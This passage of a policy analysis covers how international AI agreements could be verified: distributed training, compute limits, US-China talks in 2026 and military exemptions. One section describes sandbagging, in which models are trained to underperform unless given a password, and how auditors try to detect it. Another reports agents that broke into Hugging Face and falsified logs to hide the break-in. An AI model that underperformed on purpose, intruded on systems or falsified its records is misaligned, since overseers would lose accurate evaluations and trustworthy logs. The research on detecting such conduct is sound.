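A developer can also divide one training run among several locations. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish this from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the machines. They argue that both make training harder to detect and shut down, although export controls remain relevant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep scaling, which is uncertain, outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs by physical means within a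 decade.

Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, partly for this reason. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that MIRI's 16-chip limit needs amending, but that chip registries combined with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would make distributed training possible to monitor again.

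Distributed training would probably not block an agreement between states with good chip records, because a registered chip stays on the register wherever it goes. Where records are poor, distributed training makes the problem of undeclared chips much worse, because a state could violate the agreement without gathering the chips in one conspicuous building.

### Limits that go out of date

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the MIRI proposal would ban training. Even if the proof is correct, the model could still be dangerous, because the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do.

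Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and about 1,200 in four. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit, but at the same rate developers could match it within the limit after about 15 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

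Scher and colleagues respond by proposing limits on AI research as well as on computing, which they call regrettable but necessary. They think the people able to do this research number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Monitoring researchers is a weaker check than counting chips because a researcher can develop an idea without ordering any equipment, and confidentiality tools would do almost nothing to improve that monitoring.

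An agreement could instead lower its limit on a schedule. That would keep the rule meaningful, but each reduction would cover smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. Outdated limits are therefore more likely to shorten an agreement's life than to prevent its signing. A government that expected the rules to fail within three years might still decide they weren't worth the trouble.

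### Models that underperform on purpose

Some agreements would limit what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it, so inspectors would have to test the model. A good score shows that the model has an ability, but a bad score doesn't rule that ability out, because the model may not have used its full abilities or its developer may have trained it to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

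*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a blue team tries to identify models that a red team has trained to perform badly unless the input contains a password. The red team also prepares honest models to test whether the blue team makes false accusations. The password lets the researchers confirm that a model has the ability it was concealing. The study describes the password-trained models as an imperfect proxy, since a future model might underperform strategically, as a result of its own reasoning towards some goal. A treaty inspector would also have no password with which to confirm that a model was concealing an ability.

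Scher and Thiergart conclude that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. A mutually verified data centre could prove that the agreed test ran on the right model, but it would not make the test better at finding hidden abilities.

This problem could block an agreement that allows powerful models as long as they lack some dangerous ability. It doesn't affect an agreement to count chips or to stop training above a certain size. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model has learned by examining its internal workings, and their research may offer a way forward. Koonin wants governments to fund it as a public good, because progress would make future oversight easier. Inspectors using it would need deep access to the model's weights, and governments would be far more willing to grant that access inside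 a facility that protected the weights.

### Tests that the Prover cannot read

If the Verifier keeps its test questions secret, the Prover has to let its most valuable model answer questions the Prover hasn't seen. The Prover may worry that the test is designed to extract trade secrets or to fail any model from a rival country. Harack and colleagues describe this as the question of who watches the watchers.

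One proposal is to use meta-evaluations, which are ways of showing that a private test does what its owner says and has no other purpose. Its proponents concede that these may never be perfect, and they advise governments to keep at least part of their tests secret. Openly developed tools and procedures would still make it harder for either side to pass off a fake test as a real one.

If the shared facility releases only a pass or a fail, a test can reveal very little of the Prover's technology, but the verdict might still be unfair. Confidentiality is partly responsible for disputes over the verdict, because hiding the questions from the Prover also prevents it from checking them. The parties could first run the secret test on public models whose abilities they both know. This would expose a test that fails every model, but not one written to fail a particular model. Disputes over the verdict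 are unlikely to prevent an agreement if a failed test leads to a joint investigation instead of an automatic penalty.

### Detection that comes too late

Catching a violation does little good if the violator has already gained what it wanted. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a verifier can respond to cheating as quickly as it could have without the deal, which may not be true for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response to it.

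Suppose a banned training run takes four months. If the parties check its records after two months and spend another month ruling out a software fault, they have one month left to persuade the violator to stop. So even a check that is certain to detect a violation eventually may not deter anyone if it leaves too little time to respond.

Scher and colleagues discuss the problem in terms of breakout time, the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to ignore the agreement. Their proposal lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing models, and they accept that this makes breakout time short. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more. The proposal relies instead on strong verification and on governments willing to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if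 necessary, by disrupting the violator's project.

Better secrecy protection could give states somewhat more warning of a violation. According to Harack and colleagues, states may want to delay checks until the information is less sensitive, and every delay shortens the warning. A check that reveals less could take place sooner. The secure processors described in the previous section would go further and block a forbidden computation while it was running. Neither helps against a government that openly leaves the agreement and takes back control of its data centres. Slow detection could therefore prevent a ban on systems that might give one country a decisive advantage within months, but it matters much less for an agreement to exchange information.

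### Whether inspection and chip tracking are enough

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be "technically sufficient" to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, if governments implemented it today. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access. Better on-chip tools would later reduce the number of inspections, but the agreement could start without them. If this is right, even a very strict treaty is technically possible without new confidentiality tools, but it would expose more sensitive information, which the proposal lists as a drawback.

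The claim is an untested judgement by Scher and colleagues, who want such a treaty. They give no probability that a hidden stock of chips would survive the initial search, and they say that the success of their measures is hard to predict. They also limit the claim to "today", and they expect better algorithms and the spread of hardware to weaken the design. Later work by Koopmanschap and Barten, and by Rahman, Scher's colleague at MIRI, supports the more modest conclusion that inspectors and chip records could soon make a large violation difficult and risky but could not rule out smaller ones. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

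Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, is much more pessimistic. He argues that nuclear inspection works because making a bomb requires large plants and rare materials, whereas AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds, the methods are public, and a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather. He therefore ranks AI last on a scale of detectability, below biological weapons.

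This describes small models and existing models well. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which for now need thousands of chips from a very concentrated industry. Koonin says there is no physical material to intercept, but he doesn't consider tracking chips from the factory. His argument becomes stronger as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

Koonin also gives two reasons that don't depend on verification. Countries abandon commitments that become costly, and AI brings too many benefits for voters to support restraint for long. He would pursue only narrow agreements, for example on AI that helps to design biological weapons, AI that attacks nuclear command systems, and weapons that operate without meaningful human control. He expects verification to be easier for such specific uses, which is nearly the opposite of Harack and colleagues' view of weapons. His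 stronger argument for these bans is that countries would lose little by accepting them, and better inspection technology would not change that.

### Which gaps better secrecy protection would narrow

Better protection of secrets would not reveal hidden chips, but it could make governments more willing to allow inspections. A country whose only secrets were unrelated to the agreement could open a suspicious building with little risk, so refusing would look more like evidence of guilt. The same willingness would improve chip registers, which would make it easier to monitor training spread over many sites. It would also allow faster checks and more re-runs of declared work, and might one day let inspectors study the internal workings of a rival's model. These gains depend on governments applying the rules to sensitive places such as military data centres, which they may prefer to exclude.

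Confidentiality tools would not keep a computing limit up to date, reveal what researchers have discovered, or make other governments act when they catch a violator. They also would not fix a poor test of dangerous abilities, and a secret test could still be unfair. An agreement to declare large training runs could survive most of these weaknesses, but a long ban on dangerous AI probably could not.

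## What the United States, China and other governments have accepted and refused

By the end of their Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to limit the AI his country builds. In the public accounts, no talks broke down over inspections, because they hadn't yet turned to limits that would need inspections. This could be because the two governments don't want limits, or because they might accept limits but avoid the subject, thinking nobody could check compliance.

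### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A few months later, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed options that included official talks on military AI and a leaders' summit with AI at the top of the agenda.

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese government then announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US government at first issued no parallel statement. The article also warns that without capable agencies to do the work, the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process".

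According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing used earlier AI talks partly to steady the wider US-China relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised security channel under the National Security Council and the State Department. In 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier for the economy, He Lifeng, took charge of the talks, so AI shared an agenda with tariffs and farm exports.

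After meeting He in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi visited Washington a few days later. *Urgent* (2026), a short report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists two results on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House described the results in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Neither account mentions verification.

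The September agreement left open which incidents would count, what each side would tell the other and when the channel would start, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom pointed out. These gaps are mostly administrative. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and they would probably need technical staff for this. Each government also needs to answer when the other calls. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

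Secrecy would matter more once the governments started using the channel. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If something similar hit Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The laboratory responsible might want to show that its records were genuine without handing them all over. Cryptographic commitments to the logs, made on machines that the agents couldn't reach, would help. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A confidentiality tool could make the channel more useful, but the unfinished work in September was on definitions, staff and reporting rules.

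In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out a fuller agenda. It proposes common standards for classifying AI risks, wider participation by China and other countries, and rules on what to report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to report. Those consequences are the closest any of these proposals comes to verification. To punish a failure to report, a government has to learn about an incident that the other side kept quiet, and most of the evidence would be inside a company's systems. The post doesn't suggest inspections.

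Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices exposes little, much less than exchanging the tests themselves would.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". More than a week later, neither government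 had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A promise about military decisions is extremely hard to check without exposing secrets, because a rival would need to see inside the other side's command systems. The governments made one anyway, with no means of checking it. This was easy because the promise seemed to require little sacrifice. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". States can evidently agree to things they cannot verify when each would lose little by complying, even if the other side cheats.

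The formal dialogue was separate from the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing it within their trade consultations. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule would be the first in this sequence to place a real burden on companies, and so the first that each government would badly want to check.

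| Date in 2026 | Result | Would a check expose secrets? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A plan for AI talks, in Beijing's account | No | A matching American statement |
| September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Little, while each side chooses what to report | Definitions, contacts, a start date |
| 19–20 November | Humans involved in military decisions, in Bessent's account | Yes, it would expose command systems | Any explanation of how it would work |
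| 27 November (planned) | A second round of dialogue, with testing practices on the American agenda | Not unless the sides share the tests | A rule to check |

### Objections that better tools would not answer

Trump's stated reasons for opposing strict rules are cost and the American lead. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report in Veja, says he told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins". These later remarks come from Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed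 To Be Autonomous'*, an Epoch Times story that another website reposted. The source is weak, although Trump made the remarks to reporters.

None of these objections is about what a Chinese inspector might see, so if Trump means them, a perfectly private inspection would not resolve them. Still, his talk of moderate regulation suggests that he might accept some rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A country with a lead may be able to talk safely to its rival but see little reason to accept limits.

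The United States can also restrain China without its consent. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thinks export controls will hold its rival back has less reason to accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the rival.

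According to The Straits Times, Beijing professes concern about AI safety but opposes measures that might stop it from closing the gap with the United States. An equal cap on training runs would stop both countries while American companies are ahead. The Soviet government had the same objection in 1964, when the United States proposed to freeze missile numbers. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators read the American interest in AI talks as fear that Beijing is gaining the upper hand.

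Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Washington will accept only a deal that preserves its lead, and Beijing only a deal that lets it close the gap, no deal satisfies both, however well compliance can be checked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals can avoid this problem by adjusting the terms of a wider dispute. The United States could in principle offer China chips in return for limits, but it has been tightening chip export controls instead, and Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy.

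Accusations of theft are harder to interpret. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. China called the accusation "groundless". American officials who believe the accusation have a reason to keep Chinese inspectors away from model weights, and confidentiality tools would directly address that worry. But distillation uses the answers a company gives its customers, so privacy-preserving inspections would neither cause nor prevent it. The accusation may also have hardened American opinion against any deal.

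Fear of spying did not stop the talks. But an agreement that lets nobody into a data centre gives a spy little to work with, so the talks can't show how either government would react to inspections.

Some of the people who want to slow AI down also want to keep China behind. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown to allow time for safety work. In it, he also wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, though his proposal ends with global coordination that includes China. If American officials share his view of a Chinese lead, they will judge any deal partly by which country it leaves ahead, and verifying compliance cannot settle that question.

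Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that China could not agree to verification that let outsiders see its companies' secret weights or training methods. It says the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wants to. If both judgements are right, confidentiality tools would remove the Chinese obstacle but not the American one.

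Chatham House's judgement about China is the most direct claim that secrecy blocks an agreement. However, Chatham House cites no Chinese refusal to support it, and the public record of the 2026 talks contains no proposal that Beijing could have refused. A government could also reject the third-party access to weights that Chatham House describes but accept a shared facility that released only a verdict, since no third party would then have access to the weights. Whether Beijing would accept such a facility is unknown.

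Chatham House adds that private companies hold most of the information, and that governments often lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to make them disclose it. A president who wanted an inspection agreement might first need a law that let inspectors in. Triolo's remark about domestic reporting systems concerns a smaller version of the same problem.

### Who has asked for checks

Outside the bilateral talks, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union went further in September 2026, issuing a call on AI that includes compliance checks. This counts against the idea that governments raise verification only when the technology is ready. But endorsing checks in general is much easier than opening one's own data centres, and a country with no frontier AI company has few secrets at risk. The call would be much stronger evidence if it led a country that hosts large training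 runs to offer checks on its own data centres.

Governments' behaviour at home is a reason for caution about calling privacy-preserving technology the binding constraint. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the European Union's requirements for large AI models, citing competitiveness. The British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Foreign spying was not the main issue in either case, because these were domestic or European rules. Governments and companies may still have feared losing ground to unregulated foreign competitors, and a verified international agreement could have reduced that fear.

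The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked government for technical tools. People who think AI needs pacing evidently find the existing tools inadequate, which is some support for the view that there is a real gap. The letter doesn't establish that governments would act once they had the tools. Amodo, the engineering firm that is testing network taps, says it aims to give governments the option of proving claims about AI development, such as that a set of chips only runs finished models and trains nothing.

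The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also wrote of "pacing the frontier" and argued that AI control needs time more than chips, energy or capital. It urged Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on AI after their September dialogue. Instead, the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry gave separate accounts, with different names for the technology. A joint statement would have needed no inspectors, so a shortage of confidentiality tools can't explain why the two governments didn't issue one.

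On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which brings together AI scientists from several countries, published a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. They examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and discuss three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They treat the three as complementary, so confidentiality tools would be only part of the system.

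Shih and colleagues present this as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The paper shows that researchers in both countries can discuss the subject publicly and find common ground, but it doesn't commit either government. Its value may be closer to that of the work seismologists did to prepare for a nuclear test ban, years before negotiators needed it.

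The Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian was more optimistic. After interviewing people on both sides, it concluded that both governments were willing to cooperate and that the open question was how to do it. One interviewee, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust first because the federal government might move slowly. But a government can want a dialogue, or even an incident channel, without wanting limits. Beijing may also value the talks for other reasons. Its foreign ministry called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation suggests that Washington and Beijing disagree about where the rules should be made as well as what they should be.

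### How missing tools and missing will come to look alike

Negotiators rarely spend time on a rule they think nobody can enforce. If officials in Washington believe China could train a model in secret, they won't propose a cap on training, and nobody will draft the inspection article that Beijing might reject. Secrecy could then be the real obstacle without appearing in the diplomatic record.

Doubt about the other side's restraint could also shape what leaders say they want. Wagman (2026), in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. A president who thinks this way will say that his country must stay ahead. Outsiders will think he has no interest in limits, although he might accept them if he could be sure the other side would do the same.

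An official who opposes an agreement for other reasons can also say that nobody could verify it, which sounds more responsible than saying that his country expects to win. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it proposed inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The excuse is especially convenient for AI because the technical difficulties of verification are real.

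The absence of negotiations reveals little about whether a government rejects limits outright, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to reject limits outright or to accept them if checks exposed nothing. The chance that it avoids negotiating limits might be 95% in the first case and 85% in the second. Seeing no negotiations should then raise the observer's probability of outright rejection from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

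Now suppose the government also refuses a commitment that would demand little of it and that outsiders could check without seeing any secrets. If a government that rejects limits outright has an 80% chance of refusing, and one worried only about checks has a 20% chance, this refusal alone would raise the probability that the government rejects limits outright from 50% to 80%. The figures could easily be different, but a refusal is informative mainly when secrecy isn't at stake, because a government worried only about checks then has less reason to refuse.

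Real governments may also have both problems, or change from one to the other. Wagman, for example, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a pause, such as a sharp increase in computing power or a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI. A rival could estimate the growth in computing power partly from outside, but the share of research done by AI is visible only inside the company. Governments willing to adopt the first sign might therefore run into a confidentiality problem with the second. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough to deter it.

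### What would tell them apart

A conditional offer would be strong evidence that verification is an obstacle. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each named the number of inspections they would accept. Today, one government could offer to accept a given limit on training if the other could prove its own compliance, and might specify which records it would open. Neither the September results nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen contains anything like this. A government could make such an offer expecting a refusal, so the other government's reply would matter too. If Beijing accepted the limit but refused to let anyone read its weights, confidentiality tools would have a clear use.

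Engineers could also run the experiment without putting secrets at risk. They could do a complete check on a publicly available model, in a building that does no military work, and invite technical teams from both governments to attack the equipment. If the governments sent people and argued about the design of the network device, that would suggest they wanted a usable system. If they declined, they could not plausibly blame the risk to their secrets, although they might think the trial premature.

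The way a government's objections change as the tools improve can also help show whether secrecy is its real concern. A government worried about secrets should become more willing to agree, while one that doesn't want the agreement will tend to find a new objection each time engineers solve an old one. Seismologists had greatly reduced the original difficulty of verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests by the late 1960s, but governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. Nobody can yet judge refusals over AI this way, because no government has tied its refusal to a specific technical standard.

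If governments' attitudes changed suddenly while the tools stayed the same, that would suggest political will was the constraint. The summer of 2026 is a very imperfect example. The plan for a dialogue had produced no meeting by July, when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. By late September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, and calls for safety measures had become more urgent. There seems to have been no important advance in confidentiality tools in between. But the governments had planned to discuss AI since May, and Xi's visit to Washington would probably have produced some announcement without the attack. The attack also did not persuade either government to accept limits.

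The incident channel is already a test of whether confidentiality is the main obstacle. It requires definitions, staff and prompt answers, but neither government has to reveal its secrets. Confidentiality will therefore be a poor explanation if the two sides fail to set the channel up or stay silent after a serious incident. If the channel works, that will show they want to avoid an accidental war, but it will be much weaker evidence of whether they would give up a training run they expected to put them ahead.

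## Military exemptions and secret state computing

The United States and China have not accepted binding limits on AI. European governments have accepted some, but they exempted their armed forces and intelligence agencies. If a treaty on AI development contained the same exemption, a state could do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is allowed to check. Confidentiality tools might close this gap if governments want exemptions to protect secrets, but they would help much less if governments want to keep their freedom of action.

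### What the law leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU. Article 2, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers any type of entity, so it applies to a company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as to the army itself.

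The military exemption in *Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies only to "exclusively" military purposes, so a system sold to both armies and hospitals stays under the Act. But under *Recital 24*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by DATUREX, an army can use an ordinary commercial model for military purposes without following the Act. The exemption therefore depends on how a system is used, and the same model on the same chips can be covered for one use and exempt for another. These are the 2024 terms, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant to simplify how the Act works in practice, has since amended *Article 2*.

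The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits its parties to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law (Council of Europe, 2024). A government could still choose to apply the rules to its intelligence agencies. The convention excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

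The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret military training run would probably be exempt on both grounds.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong because governments that rely on the clause must still respect international law. But the convention does not require them to show the other parties that they are doing so.

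The official reasons for these exclusions are mainly legal and have little to do with spying. *Recital 24* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and public international law, which already governs military activity. The Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence from its work since 1949. The drafters would have had constitutional reasons to exclude defence even with perfect confidentiality tools.

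The EU exclusion may be wider than those reasons require. Negotiators settled it in the final stage of talks on the Act, and a December 2024 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, finds that it conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. A future ruling could narrow it. The Act also lets police and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Negotiators could have protected military secrets the same way, without a complete exclusion, but they did not extend this arrangement to armed forces. A military would have more to lose from a leak than a police force, but the choice suggests that governments wanted to keep defence under national control.

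These laws are weak evidence about what governments would accept in an arms-control treaty. Their main purpose is to protect people from harmful products and abuses of power. A treaty between rivals would exist largely to limit the activities these laws leave out.

### What governments have promised about military AI

Governments have discussed military AI mostly through voluntary declarations. In the 2025 paper mentioned earlier that listed options for American and Chinese cooperation on AI, Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories count 55 countries that support a US-led declaration on responsible military use. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

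Support fell at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Signatories also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

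The A Coruña declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, so fear of exposing secrets can't be the main reason for refusing to sign it. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments disliked endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. The American position also changed within about two years, under a new president, without any obvious change in what inspectors could see.

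The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead. Trustworthy verification of what adversaries are doing might reduce that fear. But the fear doesn't fully explain the refusals to sign a voluntary declaration, which a government could have left if its rivals ignored it.

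The understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covers even less. The presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the agreement Camp and Bachman describe, not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Under the presidents' wording, an AI system could still analyse satellite images, assess whether an attack had begun and recommend a response. The understanding has no means of verification and doesn't apply to conventional weapons.

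### What an exempt fifth of the chips could do

A military exemption in a product law such as the AI Act can do only limited damage, because a model trained for an army comes under the law if the company later sells it to hospitals. An agreement that limits training can't rely on this later check, because a violation can be complete before the model leaves the exempt data centre. The same chips can also serve a company one day and an intelligence agency the next, which is part of the reason Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be so hard to control.

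Harack and colleagues ask how much a Verifier should worry if a perfect verification system covers only 80% of a rival's computing hardware. They think it depends on the agreement's purpose. For a limit on training runs, rough arithmetic suggests the Verifier should worry a great deal.

Suppose a state declares 1.1 million AI chips, the number that Epoch AI traces to China, and that each performs like an Nvidia H100. If 20% are exempt, that is 220,000 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in AI training. If a chip achieves a third of that on average, it performs

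10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10²² operations a year.

The exempt chips together could then perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. That is about 2,300 times the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nearly 600 times the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A treaty between great powers might set a higher limit, so the table shows several.

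| Limit on one training run (operations) | Time for 220,000 exempt chips to perform that many | Exempt chips needed to do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 hours | 95 |
| 10²⁵ | 38 hours | 950 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 days | 9,500 |
| 10²⁷ | 5 months | 95,000 |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because no developer could split a training run that efficiently across so many chips. Many of China's chips may be slower than an H100, the exempt ones might be scattered across small sites, and the armed forces would be using most of them for other work. But even if these problems cut the total computation by 90%, the exempt chips could still perform more than 200 times the 10²⁴ limit in a year.

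The last column matters most for a treaty. At the lowest limit, a state could break the rule with fewer than one in 2,000 of its exempt chips. Reducing the exemption from 20% to 5% would hardly help, because 55,000 exempt chips would remain. An exemption would be much safer if the treaty exempted certain kinds of work, such as running finished models, and still prevented large training runs on the exempt chips.

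The data cap proposed by Scher and Thiergart, which slows the links between small groups of chips, could do this in principle. Inspectors could check it without learning which models the military used. But the groups would have to be small if the limit were as low as 10²⁴ operations, because a single rack of 72 chips as fast as the H100 could perform that many in about 16 months.

### Hiding the location as well as the work

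Harack and colleagues designed their verification scheme on the assumption that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover some of it. A military data centre could use their commit-and-recheck design, in which the rival receives commitments and later a verdict but never sees the work.

The design still requires both sides to inspect and monitor the data centre, so the rival would know where to aim in a war. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest putting some chips in standard shipping containers, which are common and easy to move.

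Engineers from both states would first inspect the container in a shared facility, check what hardware was inside, and seal it. Sensors and secret keys built into several components would show whether anyone tampered with it later. The owner would then move the container to an undisclosed place and send the monitoring data through its own network to hide where the signals came from. The owner could cut the connection, but the Verifier would notice. The agreement could require the owner to bring back for inspection any container that stopped sending data for longer than a set time.

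Harack and colleagues identify three problems, the most striking of which is that the sensors might give away a container's location. A Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and record exactly when each container's sensors reacted. A few such events in different places would be enough to locate each container. Shielding or less precise sensors would help. The owner could also insist that all the sensor data be processed privately by software it had examined.

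Repairs are another difficulty. AI chips often fail, and opening the container to replace one would break the seal. The owner would have to tolerate broken chips or keep taking containers back to the shared facility. Spare capacity would reduce the inconvenience but raise the cost.

Third, armed forces might still refuse. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether any military would provide commitments to every byte its computers handled, even if nobody could read the data. They think less detailed totals could still reassure a rival. But totals would show how much computing a military does and when it is busy, and an increase might signal a coming attack.

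One of their suggestions fits the arithmetic above particularly well. States could agree to use containers only for running finished models and do all major development in large data centres at known locations. A state preparing to leave the agreement would then risk an attack on its development sites, but some of the AI it needed for fighting would stay hidden, so neither side could expect to disarm the other by striking first. Harack and colleagues say this is suitable only if both states believe that developing new models matters much more to their relative power than running existing ones. Governments might not believe that, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much harm finished models can do.

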